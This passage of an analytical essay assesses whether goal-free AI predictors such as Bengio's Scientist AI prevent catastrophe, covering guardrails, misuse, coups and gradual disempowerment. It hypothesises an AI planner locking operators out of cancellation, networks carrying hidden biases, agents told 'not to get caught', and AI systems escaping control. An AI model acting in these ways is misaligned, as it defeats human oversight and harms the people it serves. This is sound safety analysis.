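A bigger problem is that the penalty applies only to the theories the system writes down, while its answers come from a neural network whose parameters training adjusts to reduce errors. Nobody measures the length of what the network has learned, so it could generate honest theories while its parameters contained a bias that none of them mentioned. The only remaining argument against this possibility is the one about computing power. That argument is plausible for a complicated plot, but a small bias such as "when in doubt, favour this company" would use hardly any of a large network's capacity.

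Even if training favours simple networks, those networks may still have goals, because having a goal can be the simpler option. "Choose the move that wins" is much shorter than a list of good moves for a million chess positions. If a network has to reproduce behaviour that serves a goal, adopting the goal may be the most compact way to do it. The ten-bit argument is therefore a reason to expect honest theories, but it doesn't show that a trained network will have no goals.

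### A safety argument about the network itself

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* addresses this gap with the bound described earlier, which is low if dangerous predictors are a tiny share of all predictors with similar errors and training doesn't increase that share much. The argument covers hidden aims from any cause, including a goal-seeking process that forms inside the network.

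To show why the share should be tiny, LawZero's researchers imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, the predictor might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors would make any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in 10<sup>20,000</sup> would make them all.

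The paper describes this figure as only illustrative and states that its theorem doesn't assume independence. But a hidden aim would remove independence, because a predictor that tended to approve whatever the chatbot's owner wanted would make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. If one predictor in a million had that tendency, the share would be at least one in a million, which is 10<sup>19,994</sup> times the illustrative figure. The argument depends on how often such tendencies arise, and nobody has measured this. The paper is entirely theoretical, and it acknowledges that its estimate can fail if harmful tendencies are common among networks with similar errors.

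The argument that training wouldn't increase the share relies on symmetry. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast affects which way it goes. A predictor with the goal of getting the number to 10 would forecast "up" below 10 and "down" above it. If up and down are interchangeable, training that ignores consequences favors neither this predictor nor one that steers towards −10.

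But a symmetric process can have a lopsided result. A pencil balanced on its tip has no reason to fall left rather than right, yet it falls one way or the other. Similarly, symmetric training could produce a predictor that steers towards 10, so this outcome is unlikely only if such predictors are rare. Symmetry also doesn't protect against a target that stays the same when up and down are swapped, such as zero.

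Researchers could test the claim by training many networks and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar errors. Finding several would refute it, but a search that found none would be much weaker evidence. Even if 1,000 networks all passed, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which is 3,000 times one in a million, and a predictor with a hidden aim might pass anyway.

Fine-tuning an existing frontier model is the quickest way to build a guardrail. Bengio and colleagues propose it as a short-term plan and reserve training from scratch for the longer term. Fine-tuning gives up much of the protection, because the existing model may already have picked up goals from human text and earlier training. Separating goals from capability in training is a reasonable hope with a worked-out theory behind it, but it needs to be tested on large networks before anyone relies on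 it.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

Even if training produces a predictor with no goals of its own, a scaffold can supply one, as Bengio and colleagues concede. A short program can list possible actions, query the predictor for how likely each is to help achieve the goal, and carry out the best one.

Suppose a plan has 20 steps and the program chooses among 50 actions at each step, one of which works 90% of the time while the others work 10% of the time. If it chose at random, it would almost never complete the plan. With a predictor that identifies the best action, it would succeed 12% of the time, or 82% if it could retry each failed step once. The program itself contains no information about the task, so nearly all of this ability comes from the predictor.

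Dangerous intermediate goals can also return. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of success if nobody cancels it, and its operators cancel one project in ten. An ordinary plan succeeds 81% of the time, while a plan that first locks the operators out of the cancellation system succeeds 90% of the time. A program that always picks the plan most likely to succeed will pick the second, even though nothing in the system prefers its own survival and the predictor's answers were all honest. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that asking for plans could bring back the risks of reward-seeking even without a reward.

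An honest predictor would also report, if the guardrail queried it, that the plan leaves the operators unable to cancel, and the guardrail could then block the plan. Such a system would still be safer than an agent whose goals are hidden in its parameters, because people can read the goal, change it and stop the program. They also have to trust whatever proposes the actions, or check its proposals, since it may be another neural network with aims of its own.

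*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* does not claim that such a system is safe, because its guarantee covers only the predictor. It leaves agentic scaffolds, misuse and several predictors working together to other research. *AI Safety* therefore recommends adding controls that are at least partly independent of the predictor, so that a mistake in its forecasts doesn't disable every safeguard at once.

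A company can run its predictor behind these controls, but the controls are separate code. Someone who steals the parameters, or downloads them if the company publishes them, can run the predictor without the controls and give it any goal. In deployment, goals therefore stay separate from capability only as long as everyone with access to the predictor keeps them separate.

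## Catastrophic harm from capable systems without goals

A highly capable system that never has goals could still lead to a catastrophe if someone used it for a harmful purpose, if a small group used it to seize power, or if people trusted one of its wrong answers and did something they couldn't undo.

### A drug-design program with its score reversed

Drug companies use programs that generate candidate molecules and score each one, with a penalty for predicted toxicity. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) reports that when the penalty was changed to a reward, one such program took under six hours to generate tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be toxic. These included known chemical weapons and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic. The project began as a thought experiment, according to King's College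 London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

The researchers didn't make any of the molecules and withheld the details of their method. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug design, therefore treats the study as evidence that such programs are easy to redirect, but not as evidence that the molecules are as toxic as predicted.

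The program's chemical knowledge was the same before and after the change, so it could help a chemist avoid toxic molecules or a poisoner find one. Removing a system's goals does nothing to prevent such misuse, and could make it worse if the system would otherwise have had some aversion to harming people.

### 153 beginners in a laboratory

Making a molecule requires much more than choosing it on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested how much language models help beginners with laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus, using a harmless one. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers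 that normally block dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). This difference could easily be chance. The results are compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

Other results slightly favoured the models. Participants who had them did better on four of the five individual tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps tracked, more of them reached that step. A pooled analysis of the tasks estimated that participants with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

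The researchers had planned the trial for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the actual rates, a trial of that size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the result is weak evidence that the models gave no help. It is better evidence that they didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists, since about 95% of those who had them failed. These beginners were also given a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

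### What mid-2025 models reveal about current ones

Whether the result still holds depends on why people failed. A better model will probably help if they followed bad advice, but may not help much if they lacked manual skill.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for the cause of the failures in participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One task began with a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 participants with language models as having passed this step, and 12 of them (21%) finished the task. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. On that count, the success rate in the practical part was 41%. The 29 may have been more careful than the rest, so the others might not have done as well with a correct plan. Still, bad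 advice seems to explain a good part of the failures.

The same analysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. The trial therefore probably understates how much current models would help a beginner. Nobody seems to have repeated it with newer models, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Tests on a computer already showed much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that beginners with language models were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. The models alone often did better than beginners using them. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts scored 22%, beginners with models 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%. The beginners were not getting the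 models' best answers. A model that needed less guidance could close that gap without any more knowledge of biology.

Current models still have weaknesses in planning experiments. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a preprint from the company Gamow Labs, tested whether AI agents could decide what to do next when given the records of 20 real laboratory projects. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although their responses to a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

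Supplying such a hint usually takes an expert. This fits the view of Filippa Lentzos, who co-wrote the toxicity study and says that AI amplifies the expertise people already have. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* reports her comments, along with five cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 in which researchers in unnamed countries had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited, according to enikos.gr's *Φόβοι για νέα κούρσα βιολογικών όπλων με Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. That could change as models built for biological research develop.

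Some of the experiments in Anthropic's cases resemble work that legitimate laboratories do to prepare for pandemics. This complicates the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose, because the chance that an answer leads to harm depends mostly on who is asking. Suppose one in 100,000 people who ask a certain question wants to cause a pandemic, and the answer gives that person a 10% chance of killing a million people. The chance that one answer causes a catastrophe is only one in a million, but the expected number of deaths per answer is one. A guardrail would therefore have to use the size of the harm as well as its probability. If it then refused to answer, it would turn away 99,999 people with legitimate reasons for each attacker it stopped.

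### Seizing power with fewer people

Someone who wants to rule a country has usually needed thousands of others to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet officials who opposed reform tried to take over the government, but elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, argued in April 2025 that advanced AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, so that a small group would no longer need those people's cooperation. Plots would also be easier to keep secret. If each person who knows about a plot has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, a plot that needs 1,000 people has about a 0.004% chance of staying secret, while one that needs ten has about a 90% chance.

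Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone could secretly train a widely used system to serve one person's interests. Or a few people, perhaps inside an AI company, could have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

Removing goals from AI systems would help most against secret loyalties, because a system that covertly favours one person has a goal. It would do little about exclusive access, since a goal-free predictor could still find flaws in a rival's computers or forecast how generals would react to a plan. Such a predictor could also act as a loyal workforce if a scaffold passed it the leaders' orders, which would serve as the goals, and carried out the results.

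Removing an AI system's goals could even make a coup easier. A soldier may refuse an order because he thinks it is wrong, but a system with no preferences about the world has no such reason to refuse. It refuses only if its guardrail blocks the request, and the people planning the coup may control the guardrail. Bengio recognises this gap in his essay *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, where he separates the scientific problem of controlling AI from the political problem of preventing anyone from using it to take power.

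This danger may still be some way off. Coup leaders have to control streets and buildings, and AI systems can't yet replace police officers or infantry. Other groups will also have capable systems, unless one developer gets far ahead. A coup is a catastrophe in the sense used here only if it disempowers people for a long time. Many dictatorships have ended after their supporters deserted them, but a ruler with obedient machines as supporters would have less to fear from desertion.

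Davidson and colleagues recommend, among other measures, that several groups share access to the most powerful capabilities. Even if the system has no goals, this makes a coup harder but increases the number of people who could misuse the system. If 100 people have access, probably none of them wants to start a pandemic, but those 100 have an enormous advantage over everyone else. If ten million people have access, nobody has a special advantage, but a few users may well want to cause mass deaths.

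### Trusting a wrong answer

Joe Torres, one of the researchers behind the laboratory trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". If the beginners had been trying to make a weapon, these mistakes would have protected the public. But the same flaw is dangerous when someone relies on a system for an irreversible decision. A beginner whose experiment fails can try again and learn to trust the model less, but a government that releases a new organism into the wild may not be able to remove it.

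Catastrophic harm does not require a goal. From the 1930s, manufacturers seeking safer refrigerators used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) because the chemicals were stable and not poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that this stability also let CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where they would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light.

The CFC case also qualifies Bengio's argument that mistakes would lack the coordination needed to get rid of humanity. Manufacturers around the world made the same mistake because they relied on the same knowledge. If most governments and companies consulted one AI system, they would all get its mistakes too. In most cases people would notice the damage and stop, so the mistakes that could become catastrophic are those whose effects appear late. (A correct answer can do harm as well, as a self-fulfilling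 forecast of a bank run does.)

### Refusing when a plausible theory predicts harm

Bengio's reply to the danger of confident mistakes is to average over theories, as Scientist AI's inference machine is meant to do. Suppose a government asks whether to release a modified insect that would wipe out a crop pest. The figures are illustrative:

| Theory | Weight | Chance of major harm | Weight × chance |
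|---|---|---|---|
| The insects die out within a year | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| They spread but do little damage | 25% | 1% | 0.25% |
| They displace the bees that pollinate crops | 5% | 80% | 4.00% |
| All theories together | 100% | | 4.32% |

The average is 4.3%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the release, even though the risk is only 0.1% under the most likely theory.

Averaging over every theory is too much work in practice, so Bengio also suggests searching for a single plausible theory that predicts major harm, and rejecting the action if that theory's weight multiplied by its chance of harm exceeds a threshold. Here the theory about the bees is enough. This search can be much quicker, but it is less strict at the same threshold because it ignores harm spread over many theories. If 100 theories each had a weight of 1% and predicted a 50% chance of harm, the average would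 be 50%, but no single theory would contribute more than 0.5%, so the search would not reject the action at a threshold of 1%.

Both methods can consider only the theories the system has. A system with every theory that existed in 1930 would still have approved CFCs. Bengio also assumes that the data are genuine. If a manufacturer had faked its safety trials consistently, the system could become confident in a false theory, and more computing power would not correct the error.

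The system also needs a way to identify harm. Bengio would have it consider every plausible interpretation of harm in human culture, perhaps starting from a text such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, rather than learn from examples labeled by people, which it could generalize from too narrowly. Using many interpretations protects against a single mistaken definition. But nearly every large project, such as a dam that floods a village, is harmful on some reasonable interpretation, so people would still have to decide how much harm to accept.

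Refusing can also be the wrong choice. Suppose an epidemic will kill 10,000 people without a vaccine, and the vaccine has a 4% chance of killing 1,000. Using the vaccine would kill 40 people on average, but a guardrail that refuses whenever the chance of harm reaches 1% would block it. LawZero's 2026 guardrail handles this better because it compares the probability of harm if the system answers with the probability if it doesn't.

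The threshold also has to account for repeated use, because small risks add up over many approved actions. A guardrail for irreversible decisions would therefore need a much lower threshold, and errors in the network's estimates matter more as the threshold falls.

### Whether competence is enough

Stephen Hawking wrote in 2015 that the real risk with AI was competence, not malice. This is compatible with the claim that catastrophe needs goals, because the danger he described was an AI very good at achieving goals that conflicted with ours. Bengio and colleagues agree that a dangerous system needn't hate anyone.

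The more radical position is that a competent system can cause catastrophic harm even if it has no goals. Weapons risks provide the best support for this position. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself. It argues that the immediate question is whether AI makes it easier for people with malicious intent to act on it, which doesn't depend on whether the AI has a motive. Similarly, Chin classes weapons risks as competence-based, meaning that the harm happens because the model succeeds at something people don't want it to do.

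The case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo gives this position some support. The cult had money, trained scientists and a wish to kill large numbers of people, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than it could have. A capable system without goals might have supplied some of the skill the cult lacked.

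The claim that capability alone is enough for catastrophe is too strong if taken literally, because a system that nobody uses does nothing. A capable system without goals becomes dangerous when people with harmful aims can use it or careless people rely on it. Both kinds of people already exist, so in practice a developer who releases a very capable system of this kind has to assume that some of them will use it.

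### Counting the person as part of the system

A defender of the claim can reply that the person has the goal. A poisoner and a goal-free predictor together have intelligence, affordances and a goal, so it is unsurprising that they are dangerous together. This reply is consistent with counting the scaffold as part of the system, and it answers counterexamples involving misuse and coups.

If users can supply the goals, removing the machine's own goals no longer removes the danger. Bengio and colleagues' claim is useful because it identifies a condition that developers can eliminate. They can try to build a system without goals, but the people who use it will still have goals that developers can't take away.

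The reply also has trouble with honest mistakes. Officials who released the insects would have had the goal of protecting crops, so the combined system would again meet all three conditions. But people almost always have a goal when they use a tool, so if any goal counts, the goal condition excludes almost nothing. If only a harmful goal counts, the insects are a counterexample, because nobody had one.

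### Limiting the claim to loss of control

Bengio and colleagues avoid these problems by limiting the claim to loss of control. On this reading, the claim doesn't cover the poisoner, the coup or the insects, since in each case somebody could still switch the system off. The narrower claim is much easier to defend, at least for a single system, because a planned escape from human control is hard to explain without a goal.

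Removing goals from AI systems would address only part of the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the total risk of catastrophe is 10%, made up of 4% from loss of control, 4% from misuse or coups, and 2% from mistakes. Removing goals perfectly would eliminate the risk from loss of control and cut the total to 6%. But if people trusted goal-free systems more and released them more widely, the risk from misuse or coups might rise from 4% to 6%, bringing the total to 8%.

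Misuse of a goal-free system, or a mistake by one, can also lead to loss of control. A person might misuse a predictor by turning it into an unguarded agent, then lose control of it. A goal-free guardrail might wrongly approve an action that lets a hostile agent escape. The claim still holds in that case, because the agent has intelligence, affordances and goals. But the safety of the people relying on the guardrail depended on its prediction being correct.

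## Optimization without goals: evolution, replicators and markets

Limiting the claim to loss of control doesn't deal with loss of control that nobody planned. If people gradually became unable to correct or stop the AI systems they depended on, that would be loss of control, even if none of the systems had tried to bring it about.

### Extinctions that nobody intended

Bengio and colleagues give two examples themselves. To explain why a deal between humans and a much more powerful AI might not last, they compare the AI to an invasive species, which can leave native species with a smaller role or none. They also mention the mass extinction that humans are now causing unintentionally.

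In 1859 a landowner in Victoria, Australia, released about two dozen rabbits so that he could hunt them. Rabbits went on to overrun much of the continent, eating plants that native animals depended on. They wanted food and had no goal of taking over Australia. In 1950 scientists released a virus that at first killed over 99% of the rabbits it infected, but the few resistant ones bred and numbers rose again.

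Fishing crews off Newfoundland had good reason to preserve the northern cod stock, but any crew that left fish in the sea was mostly leaving them for other boats. By the time Canada closed the fishery in 1992, the crews had reduced the stock to about 1% of its former size, and they lost their living.

The rabbits and the crews did enormous damage without the coordination that Bengio thinks getting rid of humanity would take. They could do so because each responded in the same way to similar circumstances. Humans would be harder to displace than cod, since they can see what is happening and change the rules, as Canada eventually did.

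### Flint's definition of an optimizing system

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) offers a definition that helps to separate processes like these from one-off accidents. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of states from a much larger set of starting points, and keeps doing so when disturbed. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the program corrects the new one and reaches the same answer. A satellite is not an optimizing system, because after a push it stays in its new orbit.

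Flint's definition of an optimizing system doesn't require a mind. A tree qualifies because it grows towards its full size and may regrow from the stump if cut down, but Flint doesn't count it as a goal-directed agent. Systems vary in how well they cope with disturbances. A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley from anywhere on the slopes unless a fence stops it, while a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the fence.

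Dovetail's *Defining optimization*, part of the research group's guide to the theory of agents, says that no formal definition of an optimizing system is generally accepted. Flint's definition is still precise enough to test particular cases.

### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a program written by Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, began copying itself across the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) explains that it broke in by exploiting flaws in common software, guessing passwords, and using lists of machines that trusted each other. It ran on only two families of computers. It didn't delete or alter files, but it kept reinfecting the same machines until some had no capacity left for anything else.

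Nobody made an official count of the computers the worm infected. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's audit office, traces the often-cited figure of 6,000 to an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Someone apparently applied the same percentage to the whole internet, although other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who questioned users estimated that the worm infected 1,000 to 3,000 computers and cost between $100,000 and $10 million.

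Researchers at Berkeley published the first countermeasures within 12 hours, and most sites were clear of the worm after two days. Many sites had disconnected themselves, which protected them but also slowed the spread of the repairs. If each infected machine infected four others on average, protecting just over three-quarters of the machines would have been enough to stop the worm, because each infected machine would then have infected fewer than one other on average.

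The worm had almost no intelligence. It tried a fixed list of methods and couldn't look for new flaws once people had repaired the old ones. But computer experts told GAO that a slightly better version could have erased files, or changed them unnoticed for weeks.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of US shares fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered, as FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* describes. Staff of the two US market regulators investigated for months, and Bart Chilton, a commissioner at one of them, said that their joint report had found "no one culprit". In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010) says that bad economic news from Europe had already made traders nervous, and sellers were struggling to find buyers. Then one firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth over $4 billion.

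The firm was trying to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that its program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If other programs then traded those contracts back and forth until volume reached 50,000 a minute, it would sell 4,500, even though no new buyers had appeared.

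Selling spread to other markets within minutes, and many traders withdrew. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The programs had goals only in the sense that each followed its owner's instructions, and none aimed at a crash.

The table applies Flint's definition to the four cases.

| Process | Where it tended to end up | What happened after a disturbance | Optimizing system? |
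|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbits in Australia | Rabbits almost everywhere they could live | Numbers recovered from the virus | Yes |
| Cod fishing before 1992 | Too few cod to fish | If one crew stopped, others caught the fish | Yes, until the closure |
| Morris worm | Copies on every machine it could infect | It reinfected cleaned machines until people repaired the flaws | Yes, but easy to stop |
| Flash crash | No particular price | Prices recovered after a five-second pause | No |

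The flash crash was an accident, like a false alarm in an automatic missile launcher. It shows that interacting programs can cause harm that nobody intended, but the market did not tend to stay in that state. The other three are better counterexamples because they kept moving towards a harmful result despite obstacles, though nothing involved had that result as a goal.

### Selection among AI systems

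Natural selection doesn't depend on biology. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) lists three conditions for it, taken from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems can meet all three. Companies adapt them to different tasks, developers build new versions from old ones, and customers abandon the less useful ones. Even a model trained from scratch resembles its predecessors, because developers reuse data and methods that worked.

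Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that this process will favour systems that gain influence at people's expense. For example, most companies might tell their AI agents never to break the law, while a few tell theirs not to get caught. The second kind has more options, so it will sometimes do better. Suppose 1% of agents follow the weaker rule, and the ratio of these lax agents to strict ones grows 20% each month. Lax agents will make up half of all agents after about two years and 99% after about four. If a regulator removed nine in ten of them when they reached half, they would be back to half in about a year, which is the kind of recovery that Flint's definition requires.

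The agents needn't want to spread. Hendrycks calls a system selfish if it behaves in ways that spread it at others' expense, whatever its intentions, and points out that lions kill the cubs of rival males without intending to maximise their descendants. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with two colleagues, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent AI that happens to be harder for them to interpret, since this reduces their control. The AI in this example seems to need no goal at all.

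Goal-free predictors would face the same selection. LawZero's consequence invariance keeps information about the effects of predictions out of training, but customers can still see those effects. If two predictors are equally accurate on ordinary questions, a company may prefer the one whose guardrail blocks fewer of its projects. After several rounds of this, lenient guardrails could become the most common, even though no training run rewarded leniency and no guardrail had it as a goal.

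The weak point in Hendrycks's argument is the assumption that harmful traits spread faster. In his example of evolution outside biology, Google Chrome overtook Internet Explorer by serving users better, despite the advantages Microsoft had given its browser. Customers also pay for safety, and AI companies compete on it. But customers can reward only the qualities they can see, and Hendrycks notes that merely appearing useful can help a product spread. Coding agents have moved away from having users approve each action, which suggests that competition reduces human control when control is slow, though it does not necessarily reduce safety.

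Bengio and colleagues also say that competition between companies and between countries selects for AI systems that are more agentic, and therefore more dangerous. This selection process has no goal, but it could produce systems that have goals, even if developers know how to build systems without them.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how humans could lose control without an AI takeover. One of its authors is David Krueger, whose framework Bengio and colleagues built on.

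The argument starts from why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. People vote and choose what to buy, but these institutions also depend on human work, and even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

If AI did most of this work, governments and companies would have less reason to look after people. Suppose taxes on ordinary people provide 80% of a government's revenue. A cut to education that lowers their earnings by 10% would cost the government 8% of its revenue. If AI companies paid 90% of all taxes, the same cut would cost it 1%. Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to oil states, which can ignore their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them.

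Each step could be reasonable. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defence worries about a rival with faster systems. Attempts to protect people in one area may weaken them in another. For example, if the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy food, but they now rely on a government that no longer needs their support.

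Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich but lose their influence over what the economy produces and what governments do. In the worse one, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues consider even the milder outcome an enormous loss if it is permanent.

In Flint's terms, societies have so far been able to recover from wars and tyranny partly because they couldn't function without people. Kulveit and colleagues describe the loss of this tendency to recover. It is less clear that disempowerment would itself be an optimizing system, because Flint's definition requires a small set of end states and people could lose influence in many ways.

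The scenario requires no deliberate power grab by AI systems, and Kulveit and colleagues say it could happen while each system correctly follows the goals people gave it. It doesn't obviously require the systems to have goals at all. A minister could follow a goal-free predictor's advice on every law, and a scaffold could turn its predictions into hiring decisions. After some years, nobody might be able to govern without the predictor. Chin likewise classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many systems, and concludes that much of the work of managing it has to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and whether people's basic needs are met.

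### Whether people would stop it

Optimizing processes without goals may be too slow or too fragile to end in catastrophe. The worm lasted two days, and the flash crash ended after a five-second pause in trading, but in both cases almost everyone wanted the process to stop and could help stop it with little effort. Rabbits spread slowly enough for Australians to see them coming, but Australia still has not eradicated them.

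For gradual disempowerment, the best version of this reply is Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), which objects that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes things worse. People who lose their jobs may strike, vote for a ban or start a political movement, and the expectation of advanced AI could set off major conflict before the technology arrives. Jedlička borrows from the historian Alex Roland, who said that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

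This makes an uninterrupted slide less likely, but resistance might still fail. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to use AI to predict and suppress protests, and companies to use their growing wealth to influence policy. People could also lose the ability to interrupt the process well before they felt a strong need to. A country where AI does 5% of the work could probably manage without it, but if AI does 80%, switching it off might stop food deliveries.

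Selection can also get around obstacles without understanding them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI models are dangerous, and a safety test catches 90 of them. Developers then copy the remaining models, including the ten dangerous ones. If the number of dangerous models grows back to 100, the test may miss all of them, because they are copies of models it missed before. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in much the same way.

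### Processes made up of agents with goals

Markets and governments act through people, who have goals, so a defender of the claim is right that goals were present in the cod fishery and would be present in every company that replaced its managers with AI. But this does little to support the proposal to make AI systems goal-free, which would leave in place the competition that turns an ordinary goal, such as earning a living, into a bad result.

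The reply also doesn't cover viruses, which have no goals and don't need their victims to have any beyond going about their lives.

### When a goal explains too much

The remaining reply is that these processes do have goals, or at least behave as if they did. Someone could predict the worm's behaviour quite well by assuming that it wanted to be on every computer, and under Dennett's intentional stance that is enough to attribute the goal to it. By the same reasoning, the rabbit population had the goal of filling Australia, and a competitive economy has the goal of replacing its workers.

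If as-if goals count, neither these examples nor any others could refute the claim, because any process that overcomes obstacles on the way to a harmful result would count as having that result as its goal. The claim would be true by definition and would give little guidance on how to design an AI system. For example, a developer could build a predictor that passed Bengio and colleagues' symmetry test perfectly without changing the as-if goal of the economy that used it.

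If as-if goals don't count, the claim is informative for developers, but it can't cover every way of losing control. It would have to be limited to individual systems that escape by planning, which would exclude gradual disempowerment. The paper's phrase "most categories" allows for such exceptions.

Flint describes two further properties that suggest where to draw the line: whether the part of a system that steers is separate from the things it steers, and whether a tiny change can give the system a different target. Changing a few values in the robot's memory could make it push the ball uphill, but to change where a ball rolls on its own, someone has to reshape the valley. Trees are in between, because growing leaves of a different shape would take a change to the DNA in every cell.

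On this view, a system has a goal in the sense that matters for design if someone can find its target and change it. An AI agent that follows a prompt qualifies, since one sentence can give it a new target. A goal that training has spread across a network's parameters may be more like the tree's DNA. Arghal and colleagues, for example, could redirect their maze model only by altering every layer at once. The test could therefore miss a goal that researchers can't yet find.

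A market of competing AI systems is like the valley. Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* warns that an optimizing system may contain no optimizer, and so "no one" to say which states are better. Such a system has no goal for a developer to remove, but governments can change the outcomes it tends toward. If companies had to pay for the harm their agents did, the agents with the weaker rule might spread more slowly than the strict ones, and the same selection process would start to remove them.

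## Limiting capability, restricting affordances and removing goals compared

If catastrophe needs intelligence, affordances and goals, developers can try to prevent it by limiting a system's capability, restricting its affordances or removing its goals. We can compare these strategies by asking which harms each would prevent, how anyone could verify that it had worked, what would undo it, how much less useful it would make the system, and whether companies would keep to it if their competitors didn't.

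### Bostrom's two kinds of control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar comparison earlier, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He distinguished capability control, which limits what a very intelligent system can do, from motivation selection, which shapes what it tries to do.

Bostrom's term "capability control" covers two of the three strategies, restricting affordances and limiting capability. "Boxing" restricts affordances by confining the system to a few channels, and "stunting" limits capability by limiting the system's intelligence or information. The term also covers tripwires, which shut the system down at signs of danger, and incentives that make it worthwhile for the system to cooperate.

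Bostrom's methods of motivation selection included writing rules for the system, giving it modest goals, and having it work out what people would want. These methods all try to give a system good goals, whereas Bengio and colleagues want to build one without any goals. Bostrom also considered AI built as a mere tool, but he doubted it would be safe, because a powerful search for solutions might find a plan that its designers hadn't foreseen and wouldn't have wanted.

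He thought capability control was at best a temporary measure, since people would eventually want to use the abilities they were holding back. Stunting also has to be precise, because a system with too little intelligence is ordinary software, and one with slightly too much might find a way around its limits.

### Narrow systems and filtered training data

One way to limit capability is to build systems that can do only one job. Bengio and colleagues mention training a system only on data for its task, or distilling it from a general model by training it to copy one of that model's skills. They think some narrow agents might be safe enough to operate, though not free of risk. The main drawback is that a company with 100 different jobs needs 100 systems, and none can handle work that falls between two jobs.

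Filtering training data keeps the model general but leaves out a dangerous subject. To test this, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, one on all the data and the others on data without text related to biological weapons. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and learned from 550 billion tokens.

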